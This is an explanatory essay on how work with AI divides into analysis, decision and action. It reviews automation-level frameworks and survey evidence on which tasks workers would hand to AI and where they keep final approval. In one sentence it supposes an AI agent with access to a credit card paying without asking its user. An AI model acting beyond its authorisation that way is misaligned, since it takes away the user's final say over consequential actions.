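# Human control over AI at work: delegating the analysis and keeping the final decision

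## How work divides into analysis, decision and action

Delegation means giving all or part of a task to another person or a machine. One way to share work with an AI system is to delegate the analysis and keep the decision. The AI gathers information and turns it into findings, estimates or options, and the person chooses among them. For instance, a purchasing manager might let software compare forty bids and then pick the supplier herself. She keeps final authority, which is the right to accept, change or reject a result before it takes effect.

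In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who were working on remotely operated undersea machines, drew up ten levels of automation, ranging from a computer that offers no help to one that decides everything and ignores the human. The list became a standard reference in human factors research, the study of how people work with machines, and many later scales derive from it. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for rating the risk of AI systems that companies build for themselves, cites the levels of driving automation as proof that such a scale can serve as a basis for both regulation and industry practice.

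Separate terms for analysis, decision and action are necessary because "the AI does the analysis and I decide" can describe people whose jobs have little in common, such as an accountant who reworks every figure the software produces and a manager who clicks "approve" two hundred times a day. To tell these cases apart, we need to know which parts of the task the machine carries out and who must agree to a result before it takes effect.

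### Four stages of a task

For the parts of a task, the usual reference is a model from human factors. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided the functions that a machine can take over into four classes:

- **Information acquisition:** collecting the raw material, such as sensor readings, documents or records.
- **Information analysis:** working that material into findings, estimates or options.
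- **Decision and action selection:** choosing one option.
- **Action implementation:** carrying the choice out.

Sheridan and Verplank's list gave a whole system one number, while the 2000 model rates each function on its own scale, from fully manual to fully automatic. A system can therefore be highly automated in one function and mostly manual in another. A weather service might collect readings and run its forecast automatically, while a duty officer decides whether to issue a storm warning.

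The four functions need not be automated to the same degree, because the criteria for judging automation can give different results for each. Parasuraman and colleagues judge it mainly by its effect on human performance, and then by such things as its reliability and how serious the consequences of a decision or action are. Software may read scanned invoices almost without error and still be poor at predicting which supplier is about to fail. A wrong total costs little if somebody notices it before the payment goes out, but much more afterwards. Parasuraman and colleagues also warn that automation changes human work as well as replacing some of it. Someone who used to read the accounts now has to check a machine's reading of them, which takes a different skill that people may turn out to lack when the automation fails.

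In these terms, delegating the analysis and keeping the decision means high automation in information acquisition and analysis and low automation in decision selection. Implementation can have any level of automation. Some people who want to make the choice themselves are happy for software to carry it out, for example by sending letters, while others want to do that step themselves too.

### Five levels and two boundaries

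The other scheme ranks a task by its level of automation, meaning how far a machine rather than a person decides and acts. *You Shall Not Pass!* (Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues, 2026), a study of professional software developers, uses a five-level scale adapted from the human factors researchers Endsley and Kiris. The definitions aren't specific to software. Saying that the AI "decides" means only that its choice stands without anyone having to agree to it.

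| Level | The person | The AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No AI | Decides and acts | Does nothing |
| 2. Decision support | Decides and acts | Suggests |
| *Action boundary* | | |
| 3. Action after approval | Decides, and may act as well | Acts, but the result takes effect only after sign-off |
| *Decision boundary* | | |
| 4. Action subject to veto | May object | Decides and acts |
| 5. Full automation | Has little or no part | Decides and acts |

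The action boundary is the point at which AI moves from suggesting to producing the work itself, such as code, a memo or a letter to a customer. Anyone who lets AI cross it becomes a reviewer rather than an author. The decision boundary is the point at which the work no longer needs a person's approval. Choudhuri and colleagues treat the two separately because they expect people to give up authorship of the work at the action boundary and the decisions that govern it at the decision boundary.

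Approval and veto can look almost the same on a screen, because in both cases a person sees what the AI intends and can stop it. Sheridan and Verplank place them at adjacent levels of automation. At one level, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at the next, it gives the human a limited time to object before it goes ahead. The pilot study *Automation management strategies pilot preferences and operational experiences* defines the aviation terms for these two arrangements. Under management-by-consent, the automation cannot act without the pilot's explicit consent, while under management-by-exception it can start an action on its own.

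Requiring a person's approval and giving her a veto have different results when she does nothing. She may be in a meeting, or unsure what she is supposed to do. The work stops if it needs her approval, but goes ahead if she only has a veto.

A person can also exercise a veto either before or after the system acts. Sheridan and Verplank's computer waits before it acts, so a person with a veto keeps final authority until the wait ends. Choudhuri and colleagues use the term more loosely, for cases in which the AI decides and acts and the person can override it afterwards. The person can then only try to repair the damage, so the usefulness of this veto depends on whether the damage is reversible.

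### A credit limit under both schemes

For example, a credit analyst at a bank might use an AI system to assess a furniture wholesaler's request for a credit line. The system reads the company's accounts, estimates a 3 per cent chance of default within a year and proposes a limit of €400,000. The analyst knows lending well and can spot a balance sheet that somebody has made look healthier for the end of the year, but she has no training in how AI systems work. She is therefore a non-expert user, a term that describes her knowledge of AI, not her skill at the job.

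The AI does all of the information acquisition, which is reading the accounts, and all of the information analysis, which is estimating the risk of default. The proposed limit is harder to place because Sheridan and Verplank counted such a proposal as a degree of automation in the decision, though it can look like part of the analysis. On their scale, the computer could offer every alternative, narrow them down to a few or suggest just one, each a level higher than the last. If the AI gives only its estimate of 3 per cent, the analyst has the whole choice to make, whereas a proposed limit of €400,000 has her start from a choice she did not make. In the last stage, implementation, a person or a machine enters the limit in the bank's system, and the wholesaler can draw money.

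At the decision-support level, the analyst reads the proposal and enters her own limit, which may or may not be €400,000. With action after approval, the AI writes the credit memo and fills in the limit, and the wholesaler gets nothing until she signs. She has final authority in both cases, as long as the bank's software lets her change the figure as well as accept or refuse it. With a veto, the limit takes effect at noon on Friday unless she objects, so she has final authority until then. If the limit takes effect at once and she can only cut it later, the wholesaler may already have drawn the money. Under full automation, she has no say in the limit.

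The two schemes treat the 3 per cent estimate differently. On the five-level scale, a tool that flags one odd ratio and a system that reads every document in the file both count as decision support, provided that the analyst sets the limit. The scale measures who controls the outcome, not how much of the analysis the machine has done. The four stages show that difference, and the level of automation can also be assessed separately at each stage. The default estimate goes into the file without anybody's agreement, so the bank's analysis stage is close to fully automated. At best, the analyst has a veto, if she has the time and the means to rework the number. She has final authority over the limit but very little over the estimate behind it, although producing that estimate meant settling questions such as whether the sale of a warehouse counts as income.

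Choudhuri and colleagues considered using the four stages but chose a single ordered scale, because it gives each task one level and makes very different tasks comparable. The scale loses detail, but it is a sensible choice for a study that covers tasks from mentoring to security scans. A profile by stages is better for judging how much control an analyst has through the final decision.

### Shneiderman's two dimensions

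Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, objects to all of these scales because they put human control and computer automation at opposite ends of a single line. More of one then means less of the other, and designers come to believe that they have to pick a point on the line. Shneiderman concedes that his own textbook drew the same line. He proposes treating human control and computer automation as two separate dimensions, each running from low to high. A system can then be high on both, and he thinks it usually should be for complex, poorly understood tasks.

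His best illustration is a pump that gives pain medicine to patients after surgery. He sketches four versions:

| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| **High human control** | The patient squeezes a trigger for a dose, and a lock prevents doses in quick succession | The patient squeezes a trigger, while sensors and machine learning fit the dose to the patient and prevent an overdose |
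| **Low human control** | A drip bag delivers a fixed amount | The machine chooses doses from the time of day, activity and body sensors |

Moving from the drip bag to the sensor-driven machine adds automation and gives the patient nothing to do. The trigger backed by sensors is also highly automated, but the patient, who alone can feel the pain, still calls for the dose. Similarly, a phone camera sets focus and aperture and compensates for a shaking hand, while the user frames the picture. If the camera focuses on a bush in front of a friend, the user can touch the friend's face on the screen to correct it. With a thermostat, too, the resident sets a temperature, sees that the heating has responded, and leaves the rest to the device.

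Shneiderman thinks some tasks call for high automation with little human control, and others for the reverse. An airbag must deploy before anyone could decide to use it, and people who play the piano want to do it themselves. He also warns against too much of either. His example of excessive automation is the flight-control software of the Boeing 737 MAX, which the manual did not describe and which pilots had not been trained to override. A self-cleaning oven that could be opened at 600 degrees Fahrenheit would give its owner too much control.

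Shneiderman's argument damages the four-stage model less than he suggests. He grants that the four stages refine the picture but holds that their underlying message is still that full automation is the goal. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026), a recent overview of the field, likewise cites the model of 2000 for the one-dimensional trade-off. This seems unfair, because Parasuraman and colleagues offer their model as a basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far, and it allows a system to be fully automatic in analysis and fully manual in selection. In Shneiderman's terms, such a system can be high on both dimensions.

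The objection applies more strongly to the five levels. Two banks might both require an analyst's signature. At one, the analyst can only approve or reject a proposed limit. At the other, she can remove the warehouse sale from the income, see how the default estimate changes, cap the limit, and reopen the case next month. Both banks are at the approval level and use the same amount of automation, but the second analyst has far more control. The five levels do not measure controllability, which is how far a user can set, steer, correct, undo or stop what a system does.

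They do measure final authority, and there the trade-off is real. If a limit takes effect without the analyst, no interface can let her make the final decision on it. The camera avoids this problem largely because a bad photograph is easy to retake, while a bad loan is not easy to undo. Shneiderman includes the consequences and reversibility of mistakes among the concerns that should guide a design. He also lists objective measures of control and autonomy as future work, so for now his two dimensions are more useful for thinking about designs than for scoring them.

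### AI agents

Both schemes are easiest to apply when there is one result and one moment to approve it. They are harder to apply to AI agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out several steps towards a goal using software tools. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) finds no widely accepted definition of the term, and notes that OpenAI stresses independent work on the user's behalf while Anthropic stresses that the model directs its own process and its use of tools. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* describes agents as systems that perceive and act on their surroundings with a degree of autonomy, and reserves "agentic AI" for several co-ordinated agents that pursue complex aims over longer periods.

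An agent's analysis can include decisions and actions, because the agent may go through all four stages many times before a person sees anything. For example, it might fetch a file, draw a conclusion, choose what to look at next and fetch that.

Whoever builds the agent determines how many decisions reach the user. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) argues that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability: a very able agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action. The paper defines five levels by the user's role (operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer). It runs one request, for an analysis of the economic impact of generative AI in the United States, through all five levels with the same model and tools. A collaborator hands over the reading and summarising but keeps the work on hypotheses and datasets.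 An observer can only watch the activity log and use an emergency off-switch.

At the fourth of the five levels that Feng and colleagues describe, the user is an "approver", who hears from the agent only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential. The name is misleading because, of the five roles, it sounds the most like a person who keeps the final decision. In their example, the agent picks the datasets and analyses them without asking. It asks the user for passwords and access keys, and to confirm that the report should be a bullet-pointed document. By contrast, at the approval level of the scale that Choudhuri and colleagues use, every result needs a person's approval.

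## What workers say they want to hand over and what they keep

In early 2025, Shao, Zope and colleagues at Stanford University asked 1,500 US workers which of their tasks they would give to an AI agent (*Future of Work with AI Agents*, 2025). They took the tasks from the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and kept those that people do on a computer at least once a month. Workers rated only tasks they knew from their own jobs. Fifty-two AI experts who had developed agents rated how well the technology could do the same tasks at the time. The resulting database, WORKBank, covers 844 tasks in 104 occupations.

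### Which tasks workers would hand over

The workers rated how much they would want an AI system to do a task, assuming it could do it completely, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("entirely"). The average rating was above 3 ("moderately") for 46.1 per cent of the tasks, which Shao and colleagues count as the tasks that workers favour automating. Only 7.1 per cent of tasks averaged 4 or more, and 6.2 per cent averaged 2 or less. An average near 3 may mean that most workers would hand over part of a task, or that some would gladly hand over all of it while others would keep it.

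When the same workers spoke freely, their most common worry was that AI is not accurate or reliable enough. Supposing that AI can do the whole task also sets that worry aside, so the 46.1 per cent is best read as what workers would delegate to a system that works.

In 69 per cent of answers of 3 or higher, workers said that automating the task would free them for more valuable things. They cited repetitive work and the chance of better quality in 47 per cent each, and stress in about a quarter. They were somewhat less willing to automate a task if they enjoyed it or thought they might lose their jobs as a result.

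The arts, design and media sector differed from other sectors, with only 17.1 per cent of its tasks scoring above 3. Workers there welcomed help with tedious workflow and project management but objected to AI making the content. One described something close to delegating the analysis and keeping the decision: "I create my design by myself. For research, I use AI".

### The Human Agency Scale

Shao and colleagues devised the Human Agency Scale, which has five steps from H1 to H5, to find out how much human involvement workers had in mind. Both workers and experts used it.

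| Level | Definition | Answer on the questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| H1 | The agent handles the task on its own | No collaboration needed |
| H2 | The agent needs minimal human input to do its best | Limited collaboration |
| H3 | Agent and human are equal partners and do better together than either would alone | Moderate collaboration |
| H4 | The agent needs human input to complete the task | Considerable collaboration |
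| H5 | The agent cannot function without continuous human involvement | Essential collaboration |

In 47 of the 104 occupations, workers most often chose H3, the equal partnership. Editors were the only group who mostly chose H5. The experts often thought less human involvement was enough, and they put 16 occupations mainly at H1, including computer programmers, proofreaders and travel agents. Workers chose a higher level than the experts for 47.5 per cent of tasks, the same level for 26.9 per cent, and a lower level for the remaining quarter or so.

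Shao and colleagues conclude that workers generally prefer more human agency than experts consider technically necessary. This is less certain because the question asked workers to estimate how much collaboration "would be needed to complete this task effectively", which is partly a judgement about the machine, rather than how much control they wanted.

A worker who wants more authority over a decision can have a lower score than one who wants less. The database includes the main task of a credit analyst, judging the risk of a loan from financial statements. One analyst might insist on signing every credit limit but expect the software to read the accounts well without her. She might answer "limited collaboration", because a signature takes ten seconds. A colleague who doesn't care who sets the limit, but expects the software to misread the sale of a warehouse, might answer "considerable".

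The scale also doesn't cover who must approve a result before it takes effect, which is how Choudhuri and colleagues distinguish their levels. An "equal partnership", for example, doesn't specify who decides when the worker and the AI disagree. Each rating also covers a whole task. Shao and colleagues note that the credit analyst's task includes data analysis, risk evaluation and decision-making, so a worker who wants to hand over the analysis but keep the decision has to express both preferences in one number. Studies rarely separate control of the analysis from control of the decision.

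WORKBank's one piece of evidence about the two stages, analysis and decision, comes from the experts. Shao and colleagues linked each task to the general skills it uses, then averaged, for each skill, how much human involvement the experts thought its tasks needed. Analysing data, a skill typical of well-paid jobs, ranked much lower on this measure than on wages. Decision-making was among the ten skills that needed people most. This roughly matches the division of labour that many workers say they would like, although the experts were judging what AI could do rather than what anyone wanted.

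The experts were also rating the systems of early 2025. Their ratings on the Human Agency Scale agreed only moderately, scoring 0.51 on a standard measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. They put only two occupations, mathematicians and aerospace engineers, mainly at H5, and the rating for mathematicians is now badly out of date. Experts asked today would probably rate many tasks lower. Workers might lower their answers too, because better software needs less help. It would therefore be a mistake to treat the 47.5 per cent as a fixed preference for authority, although a wish to have the final say could survive any improvement in the software.

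In recorded interviews at the start of the survey, workers described how they imagined using AI in their daily work, and 28.0 per cent expressed fears or other negative feelings. Of those, 45.0 per cent doubted that AI was accurate, capable or reliable, and 23.0 per cent feared for their jobs. Another 16.3 per cent, or under 5 per cent of all participants, said AI lacked human qualities, a category that included the wish to keep control over decisions. Workers could also have practical reasons for checking AI's output. One wanted an assistant for research but added, "I review every answer because we cannot rely on its accuracy".

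### What people ask for when nobody mentions control

A newer survey, *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026), gives a fuller picture of such unprompted answers. It asked 289 US adults between April and July 2026 about 45 situations in nine areas of life, from travel to personal finance. Each person saw one randomly chosen situation from each area. The main question about automation was almost the same as WORKBank's: if an AI system could do the task completely, how much of it would you want it to do?

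The five work situations were sorting receipts for reimbursement, applying for jobs, screening applicants, watching computer logs for security threats and drafting messages about matters such as pay. Answers about how much of the task to automate, on a scale from 0 ("none") to 4 ("the entire amount"), averaged 1.96 for work, just below "a moderate amount". The average was 2.40 for travel and 1.51 for mental health, the lowest area. Only 11.1 per cent of the answers about work favoured automating the entire task, compared with 25.3 per cent for communication.

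The average for work situations combines sorting receipts, which few people would mind handing over, with screening applicants, which affects another person's livelihood. On average, fewer than 60 people rated each situation, and those who had never done the task answered hypothetically. The participants were also unusually comfortable with AI. All had used it before, 62 per cent viewed it positively, and 88 per cent called themselves at least moderately knowledgeable about it.

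Trust in the AI agent was the best predictor of how much automation workers wanted. With their other answers held constant, each extra point of trust on a five-point scale went with almost half a point more desired automation. In a second model, each extra point went with roughly triple the odds of choosing a higher level of automation. This is a correlation, and the two questions overlap. The questions were how much of a task people wanted AI to do and how much they trusted an AI agent to complete it, so somebody with a firm opinion on either would probably answer both alike.

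Wheeler and colleagues also asked how much collaboration each task would need, in wording close to that of the Human Agency Scale. Once they accounted for trust and the other factors, the answers were unrelated to how much automation people wanted. People could think a task needed a lot of collaboration and still want AI to do most of it. This is further evidence against reading a high score on the Human Agency Scale as resistance to automation.

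Anyone who wanted at least a little automation then described, in their own words, how the AI should perform the task. A researcher sorted the 2,156 usable answers by what they contained, and one answer could count under several headings:

- 66.2 per cent asked the AI to help, suggest, explain or work alongside them.
- 48.0 per cent asked it to carry out the task or produce the finished work.
- 25.6 per cent asked for both.
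- 8.8 per cent explicitly kept review, approval, choice or the final decision for themselves.

One person in the last group wanted an agent to manage health routines "autonomously" but wanted to "approve and review major changes". Another would let an agent find a time for an appointment but not confirm it without permission.

Wheeler and colleagues see in the answers a recurring preference for "bounded autonomy", in which AI does much of the work and people keep authority over the important points. The quotations fit that description, but the count supports it only weakly. A quarter of the answers asked for both help and finished work, but that is not the same as reserving a decision. The direct measure of reserved authority is lower, at 8.8 per cent.

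The other 91.2 per cent were not necessarily content to give up the final say. The question was how the AI should do the task, and most people answer only what they are asked. Many requests also implicitly leave the decision with the user. Somebody who asks for restaurant suggestions, for example, will pick the restaurant. In other cases people may take the final say for granted. A manager who asks an assistant to find a flight seldom adds "and show me before you pay", because both of them know that the assistant should, but an AI agent with access to a credit card might pay without asking. The people most likely to insist on control, those who wanted no automation at all, never saw the question, and they accounted for 16 per cent of the ratings.

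People who didn't mention reviewing the AI's work did not necessarily want to review it. More than three-quarters of the answers about scheduling appointments asked the AI to do the job itself, and some of these people surely wanted it to do so without their approval. One participant wanted an agent to cancel a subscription and then "show [them] proof that it did", which asks for evidence afterwards rather than a chance to approve. The free-text answers don't show which people wanted no review and which assumed they would make the final decision. A designer who leaves out a review step because users didn't mention one is treating their silence as consent, as a system with a veto does when its user doesn't object.

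### What people choose when the options are in front of them

Far more people want a human decision-maker when a survey offers one. For *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025), Baumann, Urman and colleagues gave the same questionnaire to two representative samples of about 1,500 Swiss adults, one in early 2022 and the other in mid-2023. ChatGPT came out between the two, in November 2022. Respondents chose the best way to make each of seven decisions, including whether to grant a loan, what illness a patient has and whether to release a prisoner. Their answers, averaged over the seven decisions, were as follows.

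| Best way to make the decision | Early 2022 | Mid-2023 |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 7.9% | 6.7% |
| AI decides, and a person always checks and intervenes if necessary | 30.0% | 26.1% |
| A person decides, with advice from AI | 42.1% | 40.6% |
| A person alone, without AI | 18.0% | 25.5% |

The most common choice in both years was for a person to decide with advice from AI, which is close to delegating the analysis and keeping the decision. The share of answers favouring this hardly changed. The clearest shift was away from letting AI decide under supervision and towards leaving it out altogether. The proportion of "not acceptable at all" answers about AI decisions rose from 23.9 to 30.1 per cent.

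The timing suggests that the arrival of ChatGPT and the news coverage around it contributed to this shift, but two surveys cannot establish the cause. People with less education moved furthest away from sharing decisions with AI. Among those with only general education, the share who wanted no AI in medical diagnosis rose from 17.6 to 30.9 per cent. The second wave dates from mid-2023, so the surveys do not show whether people have changed their minds after several more years of using AI.

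Hiring is the scenario closest to office work. Baumann and colleagues defined it as deciding from a CV whom to interview, and it was one of the decisions where people accepted AI least. It was also the only one where support for an AI decision with a human check grew, from 17.7 to 20.1 per cent, while support for a human decision with AI advice fell. The increase is too small to support a firm conclusion, and the survey does not explain it.

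Some people may have seen shortlisting as a way to sort CVs before the real decision at the interview. But for a rejected applicant the shortlist is the decision, because she never meets anyone who could correct it. Respondents answered as members of the public, and more of them will have applied for jobs than screened CVs. A recruiter asked about her own workload might see the same step as analysis and happily delegate it.

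In about 92 per cent of the Swiss answers from mid-2023, respondents wanted a person to decide or at least check, whereas respondents reserved review or a decision for a person in 8.8 per cent of the American free-text answers. Part of this gap must come from the subject, since people are more likely to want a human to decide on a prisoner's release than on a packing list. The answers also come from different countries and years.

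But the way the question is asked probably explains much of the difference. Unlike an open question, a list that includes human oversight reminds people that they might lose it and makes it sound like the responsible answer. Most people probably want a person to have the last word on important matters but don't think to say so when they describe a task. Prompted answers probably overstate how much thought people have given to oversight, while unprompted answers understate how many would object to losing it.

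The best test would ask the same people both kinds of question about the same tasks. Wheeler and colleagues came close with a questionnaire that had a box for "more human judgment or oversight", but the box appeared only as a reason for wanting little or no automation. People who wanted AI to do a lot of the task never saw it, although the question of who approves the result matters most for them.

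### Why knowledge workers want to review the output

Talking with people tells us more about why they want to make the final decision. For *How Knowledge Workers Think Generative AI Will (Not) Transform Their Industries* (2023), Woodruff, Shelby and colleagues held three-hour workshops in July 2023 with 54 people from advertising, business communications, education, journalism, law, mental health and software development. Participants wrote down the changes they expected in their industries, sketched a policy for using AI, and discussed both as a group.

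All seven groups pictured AI as a tool for menial work under human review. As one journalist said, "The AI would produce something, and then we would say yay or nay." The groups would hand over release notes, social media drafts, lesson plans and routine legal documents. One mental health worker said they "would cry for joy" if AI could help with note-taking. Many thought AI should not make decisions, set strategy or form relationships with people.

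These workers had already accepted that AI would cross the action boundary and produce the work itself, as long as nothing took effect without approval. They wanted approval for mostly practical reasons. AI makes mistakes, and generated text might infringe copyright or clash with a brand's standards. Lawyers sign what they file in court and vouch for its accuracy, and the group of lawyers discussed a lawyer elsewhere who had submitted a brief with six cases that ChatGPT had invented. The workers wanted review to control quality and to protect the person whose name is on the document. Few spoke of enjoying the decision itself. If quality and protection are the main motives, people might give up the review once they trust the output and no longer have to answer for it.

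Most participants expected existing checks to be enough, such as senior lawyers reading paralegals' work and developers reviewing each other's code. But those checks were developed for the amount of work that people can produce. One participant in business communications had sent several hundred thousand emails in three months, too many for anyone to approve individually, and hoped AI would make this faster and more consistent.

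Work described as menial can also involve decisions. A teacher writing a lesson plan decides what the class will spend its time on, and a therapist writing notes decides which parts of a session to record. Participants sorted tasks largely by how tedious or formulaic they were, which is a poor guide to whether a task involves decisions.

The workshops were small, with one group per industry, so they show how these participants reasoned but not how common their views are. Google employed most of the researchers, and the participants knew of its involvement. The participants were also prompted, as were the respondents to the Swiss questionnaire. Before the discussion, the researchers gave a presentation on generative AI that covered its risks, which may have made participants think of the need for review.

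### What people say and what they do

People who say they stay in charge may be describing how they work or how they would like to work. *Introducing Anthropic Interviewer* (Anthropic, 2025) compared the two. A version of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, interviewed 1,250 professionals for 10 to 15 minutes each: 1,000 from the general workforce, 125 scientists and 125 people in creative jobs.

In 65 per cent of cases, the interviewees described AI's main role as augmentation, meaning that it works with a person on a task. In the other 35 per cent, they described it as automation, meaning that AI performs the task directly. Claude's usage records showed a nearly even split, with 47 per cent of tasks involving augmentation and 49 per cent automation.

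People may delegate more than they admit, but the two percentages are hard to compare. The interviewees and the users in the records were different groups, and some interviewees may have used other companies' products. The interviews also give a share of people, each describing a main way of working, while the records give a share of tasks. A consultant who develops her arguments with Claude all morning and then has it translate twenty short emails would describe herself as collaborating, though most of her tasks would count as automation.

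Anthropic adds that users may rework an answer after the chat ends. If someone requests a complete memo and then rewrites half of it elsewhere, the chat record looks like automation. The records show how much of the work Claude did within the conversation, but not who decided what to do with the result.

All 125 people in creative jobs said they wanted to stay in control of their work, yet many recalled moments when AI had made the creative decisions. One artist estimated the split at "60% AI, 40% my ideas", and a musician admitted that a plugin "has most of the control". Others, such as a writer of gamebooks, had rarely felt that AI was driving the creative decisions.

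Scientists, by contrast, wanted to delegate more than they did. They used AI mainly for literature reviews, coding and writing, but 91 per cent wanted more help with their research, often including help with new hypotheses. Trust and reliability were the main obstacle in 79 per cent of their interviews. One mathematician complained that checking the output took as long as doing the work. Some of the tasks these scientists kept were ones AI could not yet do well enough, so their choices are a poor guide to what they would keep if it could.

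Anthropic has an interest in how these findings look because it sells the product being studied. It also used that product to conduct the interviews and analysed the answers itself. It recruited participants through online platforms for paid tasks, whose members may be more at ease with AI than most workers. Participants also knew that an AI system was interviewing them about AI. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* later extended the method to tens of thousands of people in 159 countries, but all of them were Claude users who chose to take part, and a larger sample does not correct for that. Still, Anthropic published the mismatch between the interviews and its own records, and it released the transcripts so other researchers can check its interpretation.

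For *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. They used Claude in about 60 per cent of their work, but more than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than 20 per cent of it.

That result depends heavily on how the question was asked. In Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, the questionnaire for this study, the lowest available answer was 0 to 20 per cent, so an engineer who could delegate nothing had to tick the same box as one who could delegate a fifth of the job. The questionnaire also did not define "fully delegate". Some respondents may have taken it to mean work that needs no checking, and others work that needs only a quick look. If they used the stricter meaning, a low number may reflect how often engineers feel obliged to check more than how much work Claude does.

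In the interviews, the engineers said that they delegated work that was easy to verify, unimportant if it went wrong, or boring. They kept high-level thinking and design decisions that depended on knowledge of the organisation or on "taste". Many called this boundary a moving target. Records from Claude Code, the company's coding agent, show how far it had moved between February and August 2025:

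| Average per session, or share of sessions | February 2025 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Longest run of actions without human input | 9.8 | 21.2 |
| Human turns | 6.2 | 4.1 |
| Sessions that involved design or planning | 1.0% | 9.9% |

Engineers were intervening less even though their tasks had become harder. Design, which they said they kept for themselves, was one of the fastest-growing uses of Claude. Both can be true, because an engineer can ask for a plan and then reject it. But one engineer compared Claude to Google Maps to describe how such a habit can change. The engineer had at first used the app only for unfamiliar routes, but now used it for the daily commute, and "If it says to take a different way I do". The engineer had gone from using the app for information to letting it determine the route, with no single point at which they gave up the decision.

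These workers build the product and had early access to it, so they are not typical. They also gave their names on the questionnaire, and those with strong views about Claude may have been more likely to reply. Anthropic also benefits from evidence that its agent can work for longer without help. A later Anthropic survey reached about 9,700 Claude users. According to The Decoder's *Half of Claude users say AI can already handle half their work*, 33 per cent thought AI could handle 30 to 60 per cent of their tasks, 14 per cent put the figure at 60 to 90 per cent, and about 4 per cent thought it could do their whole job. The headline overstates this, because its "half of Claude users" includes everyone who answered 30 per cent or more. These figures cannot be compared with the staff survey to show a trend, because a person may believe AI can handle a task and still not want to delegate it fully.

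Usage data can also miss the workers who most want help. When Shao and colleagues compared WORKBank with Claude usage records from the winter of 2024–25, the ten occupations whose workers most wanted automation accounted for only 1.26 per cent of that usage.

Evidence from outside Anthropic suggests that people change little of what AI produces for them. In *One in five workers delegate work to AI*, a 2026 survey by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's progress, workers reported using 66 per cent of AI outputs as they were or with minor revisions, and revising 27 per cent more extensively. Light editing can mean that the output was good, or that nobody looked at it closely. A manager who reads a sales forecast line by line and changes nothing would report the same amount of editing as one who forwards it unread, though only the first has used her final authority.

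## What makes workers accept more automation

In a survey by Wheeler and colleagues, trust in the AI agent was the best predictor of how much of a task people would hand over. But trust mostly concerns whether a system can do the work. A lawyer may be sure that software drafts contracts as well as she does and still insist on approving every clause, because she would have to answer for a bad one or because she enjoys drafting. Choudhuri and colleagues studied how software developers' views of a task relate to the authority they would give AI over it. They left out trust because earlier research had covered it.

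### From free text to a level of automation

The developers all worked at Microsoft. Of the 8,000 who received the survey, 1,193 replied. Each chose two or three areas of work and rated the tasks in them, such as bug fixing or mentoring, on four features:

- **Value:** how important the task is to the project or to the developer's own goals.
- **Identity:** how far the developer identifies with the task and enjoys it for its own sake.
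- **Accountability:** how responsible the developer feels for the outcome.
- **Demand:** how much mental effort the task takes.

The developers also answered two open questions about each area: where they wanted AI to play the biggest role over the next one to three years, and what they did not want it to handle and why. Choudhuri and colleagues discarded replies that were incomplete or careless, or that had no substantive free text. That left 448 developers and 1,535 answers, each about one task.

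Three language models, one each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, independently placed every answer on the five-level scale. They worked through a fixed series of tests, from the least automation to the most, and stopped at the first that fitted. The tests for a refusal or a demand for approval came before those for a veto or full automation, so each label marks the most automation the developer would tolerate. A label stood if at least two models agreed on it. Two researchers, one of whom had no part in writing the rules, then coded a random sample of 67 sets of answers. Their agreement was 0.94 with each other and 0.92 and 0.95 with the models, where 1 is perfect agreement.

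These scores mean that the models applied the rules much as a person would, but not that a few lines of text reveal what a developer would accept. People who want AI to run security scans may not say whether they expect to approve the result. Under the rules, an answer that has AI act but mentions neither approval nor a veto falls between those two levels, and Choudhuri and colleagues counted it as approval in their headline figures. About 8 per cent of answers fell between any two levels, so this choice can have shifted the headline figures by at most about 8 percentage points. The second question also matters, because it asked everyone to name something that AI should not handle.

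### Where developers stop

In 74 per cent of the answers, developers went no further than letting AI act with their approval. In another 10 per cent they let AI decide subject to their veto, and in 16 per cent they accepted full automation. Developers who did not require approval therefore usually did not keep a veto either.

The limit varied with the type of work. For development, testing and infrastructure, the typical developer would let AI produce the work, subject to the developer's approval. For design and planning, and for an area that combined mentoring, communication, learning and documentation, the typical developer would accept only suggestions. The limit also varied within each area. Developers readily handed over test generation and security scanning, but most wanted to approve code reviews and decisions about which tests to run. One would have let a capable AI take over code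 review entirely, but with "mandatory human post-review".

### What moves each boundary

Choudhuri and colleagues then estimated how each feature related to the odds of crossing the action boundary, where AI starts to produce the work, and the decision boundary, where the work stops needing approval. Odds compare how often something happens with how often it doesn't, so a one-in-five chance has odds of 1 to 4. An odds ratio above 1 means the odds rise with the feature, and one below 1 means they fall. Each ratio here is for a rise of one standard deviation in the feature, roughly the step from an average score to one higher than five-sixths of the others.

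| | Letting AI produce the work | Giving up required approval |
|---|---|---|
| Value | 0.95 (0.79–1.13) | 1.05 (0.87–1.27) |
| Identity | 0.89 (0.74–1.07) | **0.78** (0.64–0.95) |
| Accountability | **0.82** (0.70–0.98) | 0.91 (0.76–1.09) |
| Demand | 0.97 (0.83–1.14) | **1.20** (1.05–1.42) |
| Experience with AI | 1.27 (1.00–1.61) | **1.29** (1.01–1.65) |
| Tolerance of risk | 1.40 (1.00–1.96) | **1.46** (1.03–2.07) |

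The brackets hold 95 per cent confidence intervals, and bold type marks the statistically significant results.

Developers who felt accountable for a task were less willing to let AI produce the work. One developer did not want AI to handle any of the design work, "given that I am accountable for it", but welcomed its feedback. Developers who identified with a task were less willing to give up the decision, while those who found a task demanding were more willing.

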